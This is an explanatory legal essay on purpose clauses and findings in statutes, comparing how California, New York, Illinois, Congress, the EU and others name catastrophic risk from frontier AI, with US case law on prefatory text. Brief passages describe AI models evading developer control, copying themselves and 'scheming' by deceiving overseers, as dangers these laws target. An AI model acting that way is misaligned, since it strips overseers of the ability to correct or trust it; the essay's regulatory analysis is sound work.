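# Purpose clauses in AI statutes, and whether to name catastrophic risk from general-purpose AI

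## Preambles, purpose clauses and the risks at issue

A statute's operative provisions create duties, powers, rights, definitions or penalties. Many statutes also contain prefatory text, which explains why the legislature acted or what it hoped to achieve, without commanding anything. Legislatures that write laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide whether their prefatory text should mention that the most capable AI models might cause a catastrophe.

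Prefatory text takes several forms. The long title describes the subject of the law and usually begins "An Act to". A preamble is introductory text before the enacting words, the formula by which the legislature turns a document into law. Findings are statements of fact or judgment that a legislature enacts to explain its reasons. A purpose clause, which Australian drafters call an objects clause, is an enacted provision that states the aim of the statute. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble of a European Union act, and it gives reasons for the articles that follow.

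### An invented statute

The Lake Boat Rental Act is a fictional statute that contains more kinds of prefatory text than most real statutes do, in the order a reader would encounter them.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Long title | An Act to regulate the rental of small boats on inland lakes. |
| Preamble | Whereas the lakes give pleasure to many, and every summer brings avoidable deaths: |
| Enacting words | Be it enacted as follows. |
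| Section 1, findings | In the past ten years 41 people drowned from rental boats. Of these, 36 wore no life jacket. |
| Section 2, purpose clause | The purpose of this Act is to prevent drowning among people who rent boats. |
| Section 3, operative (definition) | "Small boat" means a boat no more than 6 metres long. |
| Section 4, operative (duty) | A person who rents out a small boat shall supply a life jacket for each passenger. |
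| Section 5, operative (penalty) | A person who breaches section 4 is liable to a fine of up to 500 dollars. |

In the United States, a federal bill's long title comes before the enacting clause and so never becomes part of the law, according to Killion's *Understanding Federal Legislation* (2022), a guide from the research service of Congress. Findings in the numbered sections do become part of the law, because both houses passed them. Preambles in the strict sense are now uncommon. Killion counted fewer than ten bills with introductory "whereas" clauses across five successive Congresses. In the United Kingdom, drafters rarely put a preamble in a public bill, according to Erskine May's *Preamble*, an entry in the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, though one may still appear in a bill that is of great constitutional importance or gives effect to an international convention.

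Lawyers do not use these terms consistently. American judges sometimes call a section of findings and purposes a "preamble", as the Supreme Court has done with the Americans with Disabilities Act. Congress also writes "sense of Congress" provisions, which express an opinion, and "declarations of policy", which usually state general aims. Killion advises giving more weight to the wording than to the label, since a declaration of policy that contains "shall" can lead to a dispute over whether it binds an agency.

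European Union acts follow a different layout. The *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the drafting manual shared by the EU's Parliament, Council and Commission, prescribes a title, a preamble, enacting terms and any necessary annexes. The preamble begins with citations, which identify the act's legal basis and the main steps in its adoption, followed by recitals. Under the manual, recitals must not contain commands or political exhortations, so a European version of the boat law would mention the 41 drownings in a recital and require life jackets in an article.

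### What the purpose clause changes

Suppose two friends rent a five-metre rowing boat, and the owner gives them only one life jacket because he argues that the friend who is rowing is not a passenger. Ordinary English allows this reading, since people often distinguish the passengers in a car from its driver, but it also allows "passenger" to mean anyone aboard. Section 4 leaves the question open, though the purpose clause in section 2 very nearly settles it. A rower who falls in can drown like anyone else, so a court that consults the purpose clause has good reason to choose the wider meaning, which requires the owner to provide two jackets.

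If section 2 instead gave the purpose as "to protect people who entrust themselves to a professional boatman", the narrow reading of "passenger" would become the natural one, even though the wording of section 4 would be the same.

A different owner rents out seven-metre boats with no life jackets, and two of his customers drown. Applying the Act to him would serve its purpose, but his boats exceed the six-metre limit in the definition. The definition uses the word "means", and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) explains that "means" is exclusive, while "includes" leaves room for further items. The owner has therefore not breached the Act, and the families cannot rely on section 2 alone because it places no duty on anybody. To cover boats like his, the legislature would have to amend section 3.

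A provision with a number in it can still be open to argument. If a boat measures 5.9 metres along the hull and 6.2 metres with its outboard motor, the limit is still six metres, but the meaning of "long" is in doubt, and the purpose clause can again help interpret the word.

Courts have refined and contested these basic effects, and they differ from one legal system to another. In outline, prefatory text may do four jobs:

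- It can help a court choose between possible meanings of an operative provision.
- It can support the validity of the statute, for instance with findings that show why the subject falls within the legislature's powers or why a harm justifies a restriction on speech.
- It can direct a regulator, if the statute ties official decisions to the stated aims.
- It can inform the public, and the people who must comply, of the reason for the law.

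Not every purpose clause can do all of this. New Zealand's drafting guidance, *Designing purpose provisions and statements of principle*, distinguishes clauses that describe the contents of an act from clauses that state a policy. Section 3 of the country's Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014 is descriptive, since its stated purpose is to give effect to parts of a settlement of historical claims. The Official Information Act 1982, by contrast, states a policy of progressively making more official information available, so that people can take a fuller part in government and hold ministers to account. If section 2 of the boat law had been descriptive, reading "to require the supply of life jackets to passengers", it would have been accurate but no help in the dispute over the rower.

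The US House of Representatives' Office of the Legislative Counsel, which drafts bills for members, discourages purpose statements that merely summarise a bill. They are redundant at best, and a court may draw unforeseen conclusions from any mismatch between the summary and the operative text. The Office also considers findings generally unnecessary, except those that help establish Congress's power over an activity. It accepts that stating the objective may clarify a particularly complex provision. On this view, a drafter needs a definite reason to add a sentence about catastrophic risk, or anything else, to the front of a statute.

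### The models and the dangers

An AI model, the core of an AI product, is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts using data until the model gives useful output. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about chemistry. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines general-purpose AI models by their generality and their capacity for integration into other systems.

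A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, but a company needs to know whether its own model does, so lawmakers have often used a measurable criterion, the amount of computation that went into training. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of 27 July 2026, presumes that a model belongs in the most capable class if its training took more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. This threshold is the counterpart of the six metres in the boat law, except that the Commission may amend it by a procedure in the article and may use other criteria to include a model that falls below it. The Commission notes that only a handful of companies currently develop models of this class.

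Lawmakers usually cite three ways general-purpose AI models could cause a catastrophe, and all three appear in Recital 110 of the EU AI Act.

One risk is that people will use general-purpose AI to make weapons. Making biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons takes expertise that few people have. A model that could supply part of that expertise, by explaining a procedure or finding the fault in a failed attempt, might enable people to make a weapon they could not otherwise make. They would still need materials, equipment and the will to do harm.

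Large cyberattacks are another risk. An attacker must find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it and then carry out the intrusion. A capable model may help at each stage, and because software runs in many copies at once, an attack can too. An attack on power grids, water supplies or hospitals could do catastrophic damage.

People could lose control of a model without anyone acting maliciously. The model might pursue aims that its developers did not intend, in ways that people could not correct or stop. On this risk, the recital mentions alignment with human intent, meaning how well what a model does matches what people want from it, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

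Because this last case has no wrongdoer, a purpose clause that mentions only misuse may not cover it. An AI statute might require companies to report a "dangerous incident", leave the phrase undefined, and give its purpose as "to prevent the misuse of AI". A terrorist's use of a model fits that purpose, but if a model escapes its developer's control, nobody has misused anything, and the company could argue that it need not report the escape. As in the rower's case, a purpose that describes only part of the danger can narrow the meaning of the provisions that follow it.

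### Catastrophic, global-scale, existential and systemic risk

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Terms for large risks mostly describe how severe and widespread the harm would be, and none of them implies that the harm is likely.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, even if the harm stays within one region. Global-scale risk is the risk of harm that would reach many countries or humanity as a whole. Existential risk, in its narrowest sense, is the risk of human extinction. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 makes similar distinctions, and its definitions appear in *Title 6—Domestic Security* (govinfo). It defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area. A "global catastrophic risk" concerns events that could significantly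 harm or set back human civilization at the global scale, and an "existential risk" is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The same section lists deliberate and accidental threats from emerging technologies alongside pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. These definitions apply only within their own part of the Code, so an AI statute that used the terms would have to define them itself or refer to the definitions in Title 6.

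Suppose someone releases a pathogen that a model helped design. If it kills five thousand people in one city before doctors contain it, the event is a catastrophe but not a global one. If it spreads and kills hundreds of millions, it is a global catastrophe, though humanity may recover. If nobody survives, it is an existential catastrophe.

The French AI safety centre CeSIA's textbook separates the cause of a harm from its size. It grades risks by how many people they affect and how far they extend in space and time, and treats misuse and misalignment as causes that may produce harm on a global scale. Under this scheme, an AI-driven attack on one country's power grid is serious but local. A catastrophe could also build up from smaller harms rather than arrive as a single event.

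"Existential" is the most difficult of these words for a drafter. Writers commonly use it to include outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent collapse of civilization or an inescapable dystopia. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recommends plain "extinction" when that is what a writer means. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* adds that, in the broad sense, whether a scenario counts depends on what would fulfil or destroy humanity's potential, and therefore on one's moral theory. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves surveyed the possible definitions and found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". A court should not have to settle that debate to apply a reporting duty. A statute that uses the word at all would do better to follow Congress and define it as extinction.

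In the EU AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, not a further step on this scale. It covers significant effects on the Union market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the chain of companies and products that use a model. Recital 110 lists weapons and loss of control, but also discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. It describes a chain reaction that could affect up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire ...". A model that spread discriminatory content across a continent might therefore pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life. A legislature that used the term to mean catastrophe would name a much wider class of harms than it intended.

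### The question for an AI statute

A legislature must first decide whether to name catastrophic or global-scale risk from general-purpose AI, or to use a broad word such as "safety" and let readers infer that it covers such risk. If it names the risk, it must also decide where. The boat law could mention drowning in the long title, where it would carry little weight; in a finding, as evidence of a problem; in the purpose clause, as a guide to interpreting ambiguous words; or in section 4, as part of the duty. An AI statute could mention "mass casualties" or "loss of human control" in any of the same places.

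The remaining issue is what effect the legislature wants the words to have, and whether the operative provisions allow it. Findings about mass casualties could help a court decide how far a duty to test frontier models extends, but they would have almost no effect in a statute whose only duty was to label chatbots as machines.

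## What existing AI laws and bills say about catastrophic risk

Three American states have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to plan for catastrophic risk, and all three define the term in almost the same words. The legislatures differed in how much they explained their reasons. California's findings mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. New York's refer to catastrophic risks without giving examples, and the Illinois law has no findings or purpose clause between its title and its definitions. The European Union put its list of dangers in a recital. The purposes stated in South Korea's and Japan's AI laws are too broad to show whether the legislatures had catastrophe in mind.

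### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature first tried to address catastrophic AI risk in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against "critical harm", be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Only one of its four opening findings, (c), described a danger. The legislature found that, without proper human controls, people might use future AI to create "novel threats", including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and weapons for cyberattack.

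Those examples are all weapons, which implies that someone intends to use them. The definition of critical harm was wider. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale, even without a malicious user, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

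The mismatch could have mattered because the definition ended with an open category of "other grave harms" of comparable severity. For example, a model that helps run a power grid might mispredict demand in a cold winter and cut off power to a whole region. Hundreds of people could die even though the model did nothing that would be a crime if a human operator did it. California's Attorney General would have had to rely on the open category, and the developer could have argued that finding (c) shows the legislature was worried about weapons. That argument is fairly weak, since the definition already included harm without a malicious user, but a finding that mentioned malfunctions would have ruled it out.

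The findings in California's SB 1047 do not mention human extinction, although legislators had been warned about it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), began by quoting a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that loss of control could end in human extinction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for "a major catastrophe" before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected to selecting models by the cost and computation of their training. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the threshold could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said that the bill ignored whether a model was being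 used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that any California-only approach had to rest on empirical evidence.

### California's SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to put the report's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, according to his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

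The act's full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

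The text opens with sixteen findings, three of which mention catastrophic risk. In finding (j), the legislature recorded "concern" that advanced AI could pose such risks through "both malicious uses and malfunctions" unless developers take reasonable precautions. It gave three examples, each with a counterpart in the operative definition of catastrophic risk, though an example and its counterpart sometimes differ in scope.

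| Finding (j) | Operative definition, section 22757.11(c) |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled hacking | A cyberattack by a model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Biological attacks | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
| Loss of control | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| No counterpart | Unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it |
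| No threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is wider than finding (j) on weapons but narrower on hacking. For example, a criminal gang might use a frontier model to attack a hospital network, directing it at every step, and kill 60 patients. This is plainly malicious, AI-enabled hacking, but on an ordinary reading it falls outside the definition because humans supervised the attack throughout. SB 1047, by contrast, would have covered a model that gave "precise instructions" for such an attack. Finding (j) cannot add the case to SB 53, because the definition uses "means" and is therefore exhaustive.

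Now suppose the gang types a single instruction and leaves the model to work for two days. Whether one instruction amounts to "meaningful" oversight is open to argument. Finding (j) may help, because it shows that the legislature was thinking about malicious hackers as well as malfunctioning machines. This supports treating the attack as unsupervised even though a person started it.

A reader who looks up the law in California's Business and Professions Code may not see the finding. The findings are in Section 1 of the act, which is law but is not part of the code. Section 2 adds a new chapter to the code containing the definitions and duties. That chapter has no purpose clause, although it requires a state department to consider "the purposes of this chapter" when it recommends updates to certain definitions. The closest thing to a statement of those purposes is in Section 1, where finding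 (o) describes potential catastrophic risk from frontier AI as something "which this act aims to address", and finding (p) declares an intent to create more transparency.

In two findings, the legislature seems to answer Newsom's veto message. Finding (o) cites the working group's report and testimony from legislative hearings, which provide some of the evidence he had asked for. In finding (n), the legislature accepted his point about smaller models, saying that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". That sentence also limits how finding (j) can be used. If a prosecutor cited the act's protective aim to extend it to a small but dangerous model, the developer could point out that the legislature had considered such models and left them for later legislation.

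To an ordinary reader, "catastrophic" may suggest something larger than the act requires. An incident that seriously injures 51 people can qualify, and the act has no higher tier for an event that kills millions. The definition is also limited to a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up over many smaller events. Neither the findings nor the definition contains the words "global" or "existential".

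### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that the legislature would make later. She signed the amending law on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the version of the amending bill that Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in January, replaced the original article with one modelled closely on SB 53. The original used the term "critical harm" and set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The new article adopts California's term, its threshold of 50 and its three kinds of dangerous conduct. Most of the findings also came from California, including the hope that AI will improve "wildfire forecasting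 and prevention".

New York's finding 7, on danger, repeats the opening of California's finding (j) but stops at "catastrophic risks", omitting the distinction between malicious uses and malfunctions and the three examples. For most cases this changes little, because the definition supplies the detail. But in the case of the gang that gives one instruction, a New York court would have the same ambiguous words about human oversight and no finding about malicious hackers to help interpret them. The bill also has no equivalent of California's finding (n), which a developer could cite to show that the legislature deliberately left smaller models for later.

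Prefatory text may do little to determine a law's specific requirements. In their findings, the California and New York legislatures both called "timely reporting" of critical safety incidents essential, but California gave developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and New York gave them 72 hours. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

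Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many of its duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The statute, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and goes further than California by requiring annual independent audits. Its long title is "An Act concerning business", and the definitions come right after the short title in Section 1, so nothing at the front explains why the legislature acted.

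Illinois legislators sometimes write findings for AI bills. A separate proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, opened with a section of them. SB 315 does not open with findings, which may cause a small difficulty because its section 15 requires the state's emergency management agency to report on developments "relevant to the purposes of this Act". The agency will have to work out those purposes from the definitions and duties. That should not be hard, because they often use the phrase "catastrophic risk", but no sentence ranks preventing catastrophe against other aims, such as informing the public.

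The law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, was much more direct outside the statute. In a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she described the aim as putting safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Two months later, she and the lead sponsors of the California and New York laws issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It urged AI companies to agree on a pace of development that outside parties could verify, and described such coordination as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The three laws require publication, reporting and, in Illinois, audits, but they do not regulate the pace of development, so anyone who took the statement as a guide to their purposes would expect too much of them.

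### Laws and bills in Congress

Congress has defined risks on a larger scale than any state has, in a law that imposes no duties on AI companies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, enacted as part of that year's defence authorisation act, defines global catastrophic risk and existential risk separately. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess such risks, report to Congress and plan for them. The Act covers AI through its reference to emerging technologies. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, produced the first assessment in 2024 and treated AI as one of six hazards, alongside nuclear war and severe pandemics. The definitions have therefore affected what the government studies.

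The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, lists the dangers that a government programme would have to evaluate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns about the dangers of superintelligence, summarises and strongly supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Developers would have to give the Department of Energy detailed information about their most advanced systems before deploying them. The department would evaluate those systems for loss of control, use as weapons, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people overseeing it. It would also examine whether they could become superintelligent, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Because the department's duties would name loss of control,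 officials would not need a separate finding in the statute to know that it is covered.

The most detailed federal proposal on frontier models began as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They published it on 4 June 2026 to invite comments before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), has a blank long title. Its table of contents goes directly from the short title to a title on frontier AI governance, with no general findings in between.

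The draft bill addresses catastrophic risk in the duties it places on developers instead. Large developers would have to publish a framework that discloses catastrophic risks, report accidents and submit to audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock, a researcher on AI law, compared the draft with the state laws and wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that some of its transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. The sponsors appear to have borrowed SB 53's operative text but not its findings.

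This would matter more if the draft became law, because for three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock expects courts to read that phrase broadly, and even the narrowest reading he discusses covers the California, New York and Illinois laws. Nobody could then enforce the duties that finding (j) explains.

He also warns that a defined term has limited effect. Under SB 53, a company can comply by publishing a document that covers every required topic but contains very little. He says Elon Musk's company xAI does this with a "barebones" framework, despite Musk's frequent public statements about existential risk. The federal draft would address the problem by letting the Department of Commerce set minimum standards for such documents, which an opening sentence about catastrophe in SB 53 could not do.

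Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced one part of their draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is dated 22 July 2026 and would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers. This time the long title is complete. It describes federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which points to Congress's constitutional power over commerce. The full name behind the acronym includes "Risk Oversight". Section 2 goes straight to definitions.

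### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a purpose clause, a definition and a recital that bear on catastrophic risk, and they become more specific in that order. The purpose clause, in Article 1, aims for a well-functioning internal market and the uptake of trustworthy AI, together with a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. This protection is against the harmful effects of AI "systems", meaning finished products. Article 1 mentions general-purpose models only later, in a list of the subjects the regulation covers.

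The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), is broad enough to include an engineered pandemic. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". Neither article mentions pandemics, weapons or models escaping human control.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists the dangers, from weapons and cyberattacks to loss of control and self-copying models, but no article does. The recital does not use the word "catastrophic". In the European Commission's online text, it describes the dangers as matters to which "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention". The cautious "so far" leaves room for later additions. The recital also attributes the list to others, whereas California's legislature stated a concern as its own.

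Article 3(65) does not mention self-replication, so if a provider disputed that it was a systemic risk, the Commission could cite the recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot add a duty. The argument should be easier than the one over hacking under California's SB 53, because the EU definition has general words that the recital can illustrate. SB 53 has a closed list, so an example in a finding falls outside the law unless it fits one of the items. The drawback of the EU's approach is uncertainty for companies, which cannot check a potential harm against a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

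### Laws with general purposes

South Korea's framework act on AI, in force since January 2026, shows that a legislature can regulate frontier models without explaining the danger. Its purpose clause refers to protecting people's rights and dignity, improving their quality of life and strengthening national competitiveness. Yet Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of systems trained with more computation than a threshold set by presidential decree. The threshold suggests that the legislature had the most capable models in mind. If a company doubted whether the duty covered a model evading control during testing, the purpose clause could be used to argue either way, since protecting people supports a wide reading of "risks" while competitiveness supports a lighter burden.

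Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 has a similarly broad purpose, to improve people's lives and develop the economy. Its basic principles mention danger and give crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. "Crime" could cover a terrorist using a model to build a weapon, but the other examples suggest more ordinary harms. The difference has little practical effect at present, because the act calls for businesses to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties.

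The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty's preamble expresses concern about threats to human dignity, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and gives as examples discrimination and the repressive use of AI, such as unlawful surveillance and censorship. Article 16 requires governments to adopt measures against risks to those interests, taking account of how severe and probable the effects are. Mass deaths would affect the right to life, so a government could address catastrophic risk under the treaty, but the preamble gives it no particular reason to prioritise that risk.

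### The texts compared

The table gives the position in October 2026. "Named" means that the text refers to catastrophic risk or to specific dangers of that kind.

| Instrument | Status | Named? | Where | In what words | Matching operative provision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Yes | Finding (c) and definition | "weapons of mass destruction" | Yes, and wider than the finding |
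| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes | Findings (j), (n), (o) and definition | "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" | Mostly; narrower on hacking |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; in effect January 2027 | Yes | Finding 7 and definition, in the amending bill as introduced | "catastrophic risks" | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; in effect January 2027 | Yes | Definition; no opening findings | "catastrophic risk" | Yes, with audits from 2028 |
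| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes | Operative provisions; no general findings at the front | Close to SB 53 | Yes, with federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, 2026 | Not in its opening text | Short title refers only to risk | "Risk Oversight" | Audits and transparency reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Yes | Mandate of the evaluation programme | Loss of control, weapons, scheming | Yes, disclosure before deployment |
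| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Law since December 2022 | Yes, for all hazards | Definitions | "human extinction" | Yes, but only for officials |
| EU AI Act | In force; model duties since August 2025 | Yes | Recital 110 | Weapons, cyberattack, control, self-replication | In general terms, as "systemic risk" |
| South Korea's AI framework act | In force since January 2026 | No | General purpose clause | Rights, dignity, competitiveness | Risk duty above a computing threshold |
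| Japan's AI promotion act | In force since 2025 | No | General purpose and principles | Crime, data leaks, copyright | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | No | Preamble | Human rights, democracy, rule of law | General duty on governments to manage risk |

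## How United States courts read findings and purposes

American courts use prefatory text to resolve ambiguity in an operative provision, but not to override clear operative words. Killion similarly advises congressional staff that titles and general statements of purpose can help explain a substantive provision but generally will not displace its plain language. But judges often disagree about whether the operative words are clear, and some consult the findings before deciding.

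### Where the rule came from

In the sixteenth century, English judges claimed a power to extend or narrow a statute according to its "equity", which they worked out by imagining how a reasonable lawmaker would have decided the case before them. *The Enacted Purposes Canon* (Stack, 2019) describes how Parliament responded by adding preambles to give judges its actual reasons. Sir James Dyer, a prominent judge, considered the preamble a key to the minds of the act's makers. Drafters later wrote operative provisions in more detail, and by the eighteenth century courts had begun to treat the preamble as mere description, useful only where those provisions were unclear.

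The US Supreme Court took the same position in Yazoo & Mississippi Valley Railroad v. Thomas (1889), a dispute over a railroad's tax exemption. It held that a preamble is "no part of the act", so it cannot confer powers, and it cannot control the words of the act "unless they are doubtful or ambiguous".

That reasoning fits a true preamble, but not findings and purpose clauses, which are part of the act. The Court has still applied much the same limit to them. In Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey (1998), a prisoner sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) after officials refused him a place in a boot camp because he had high blood pressure. The officials pointed out that the act's findings and purposes did not mention prisons. The Court called this irrelevant because the operative text unambiguously covered prisons.

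Under Yeskey, if an AI statute clearly requires developers to report every death that a model causes, a developer cannot escape the duty by arguing that the findings mention only weapons.

The best-known modern statement of the rule comes from a constitutional case, District of Columbia v. Heller (2008). The Second Amendment opens with the words "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", and then protects the right of the people to keep and bear arms. The District of Columbia, which had banned handguns, argued that the opening words confined the right to service in a militia. Justice Antonin Scalia, relying on nineteenth-century treatises about statutory preambles, wrote for a majority of five that a prefatory clause may resolve an ambiguity in the operative clause but may not limit or expand its scope. He therefore interpreted the operative clause first,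 found an individual right that did not depend on militia service, and then checked that this result was consistent with the opening words.

The order in which the Court read the clauses probably affected the result. A judge who starts with the militia is more likely to find a military meaning in "bear arms" than one who starts with "the right of the people". Dennis Henigan, a critic of the decision, objected that the old treatises discussed text placed before the enacting words, while the militia clause is inside the amendment. Stack adds that the Court in Heller simply assumed that a stated purpose cannot affect the scope of a command. He does not think the decision should govern purpose clauses that Congress enacts, but a lawyer who wants a court to disregard a finding will cite it.

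### Sutton: a number in a finding

The ADA, passed in 1990, protects people with a "disability", which includes an impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity. Two very short-sighted sisters applied to be pilots at United Air Lines. They saw well with glasses, but the airline rejected them because their eyesight without glasses was below its minimum. The definition did not specify whether to judge an impairment with or without correction. The Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had both concluded that it should be judged without correction.

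In Sutton v. United Air Lines (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that the Americans with Disabilities Act did not protect two nearsighted sisters who had sued the airline, because glasses or contact lenses corrected their vision. It relied mainly on the act's first finding, that "some 43,000,000 Americans have one or more physical or mental disabilities". More than 100 million Americans needed glasses or contact lenses, so the Court reasoned that Congress would have given a far higher figure if it had meant to count people whose impairments were corrected. The Court thus limited who could sue by relying on a figure that Congress had included to show how large the problem was.

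Shobe argues in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* that other findings in the ADA better supported the same result. They described disabled people as isolated, politically powerless and "a discrete and insular minority", a poor description of people who wear glasses as a group. The majority opinion did not mention those findings. Shobe suggests that some justices in the majority may have wanted to avoid seeming to reason from the law's general aims, and that a numerical finding looked more like ordinary statutory text. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, relied mostly on committee reports and argued that a law meant to remedy discrimination should be read generously.

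Congress rejected Sutton in the ADA Amendments Act of 2008. It enacted a finding that the decision had narrowed the protection Congress intended, and it listed rejecting the Court's reasoning among the new law's purposes. It also rewrote the finding that contained the 43 million figure, omitting the number, and deleted the finding about a discrete and insular minority. Besides changing the findings and purposes, Congress added an operative rule that requires courts to ignore the benefit of aids and medicines when they decide whether an impairment is substantial, with an exception for ordinary glasses and contact lenses.

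An AI statute could create the same problem. Suppose it contains a finding that "five companies now develop frontier models", and a regulator later applies the statute to a sixth company that was already in business when the law passed. The company could argue that the legislature counted the developers it meant to regulate and left this one out. The argument would fail if the statute defined a frontier model by a clear computing threshold. If the definition instead covered models "among the most capable", the finding could help the company win.

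### Cline: findings that limited who was protected

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 prohibits discrimination against "any individual" because of "such individual's age", and it protects workers aged 40 and over. General Dynamics agreed with a union to stop providing health insurance to future retirees, except those who were already at least 50. Dennis Cline and other workers in their forties sued, since they had lost a benefit because of their age. The federal court of appeals thought the words were so clear that the act had to cover their case.

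The Supreme Court reversed that decision in General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline (2004). The act's findings described older workers' difficulty in keeping jobs and finding new ones. Nothing in them suggested that employers were favouring older workers over younger ones. The Court read the operative words together with those findings and the legislative history (committee reports and other records of the bill's passage) and concluded that "age" here meant old age. An employer could therefore favour a 52-year-old over a 45-year-old.

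Cline is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the working rule. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the plain text settled the case in the workers' favour. The majority could answer that "age" has two ordinary meanings, but few readers would have noticed the second without knowing what problem Congress had described. The findings helped to reveal the ambiguity as well as resolve it. It is uncertain how much they contributed on their own because, as Shobe notes, the Court treated them and the legislative history as a single body of evidence.

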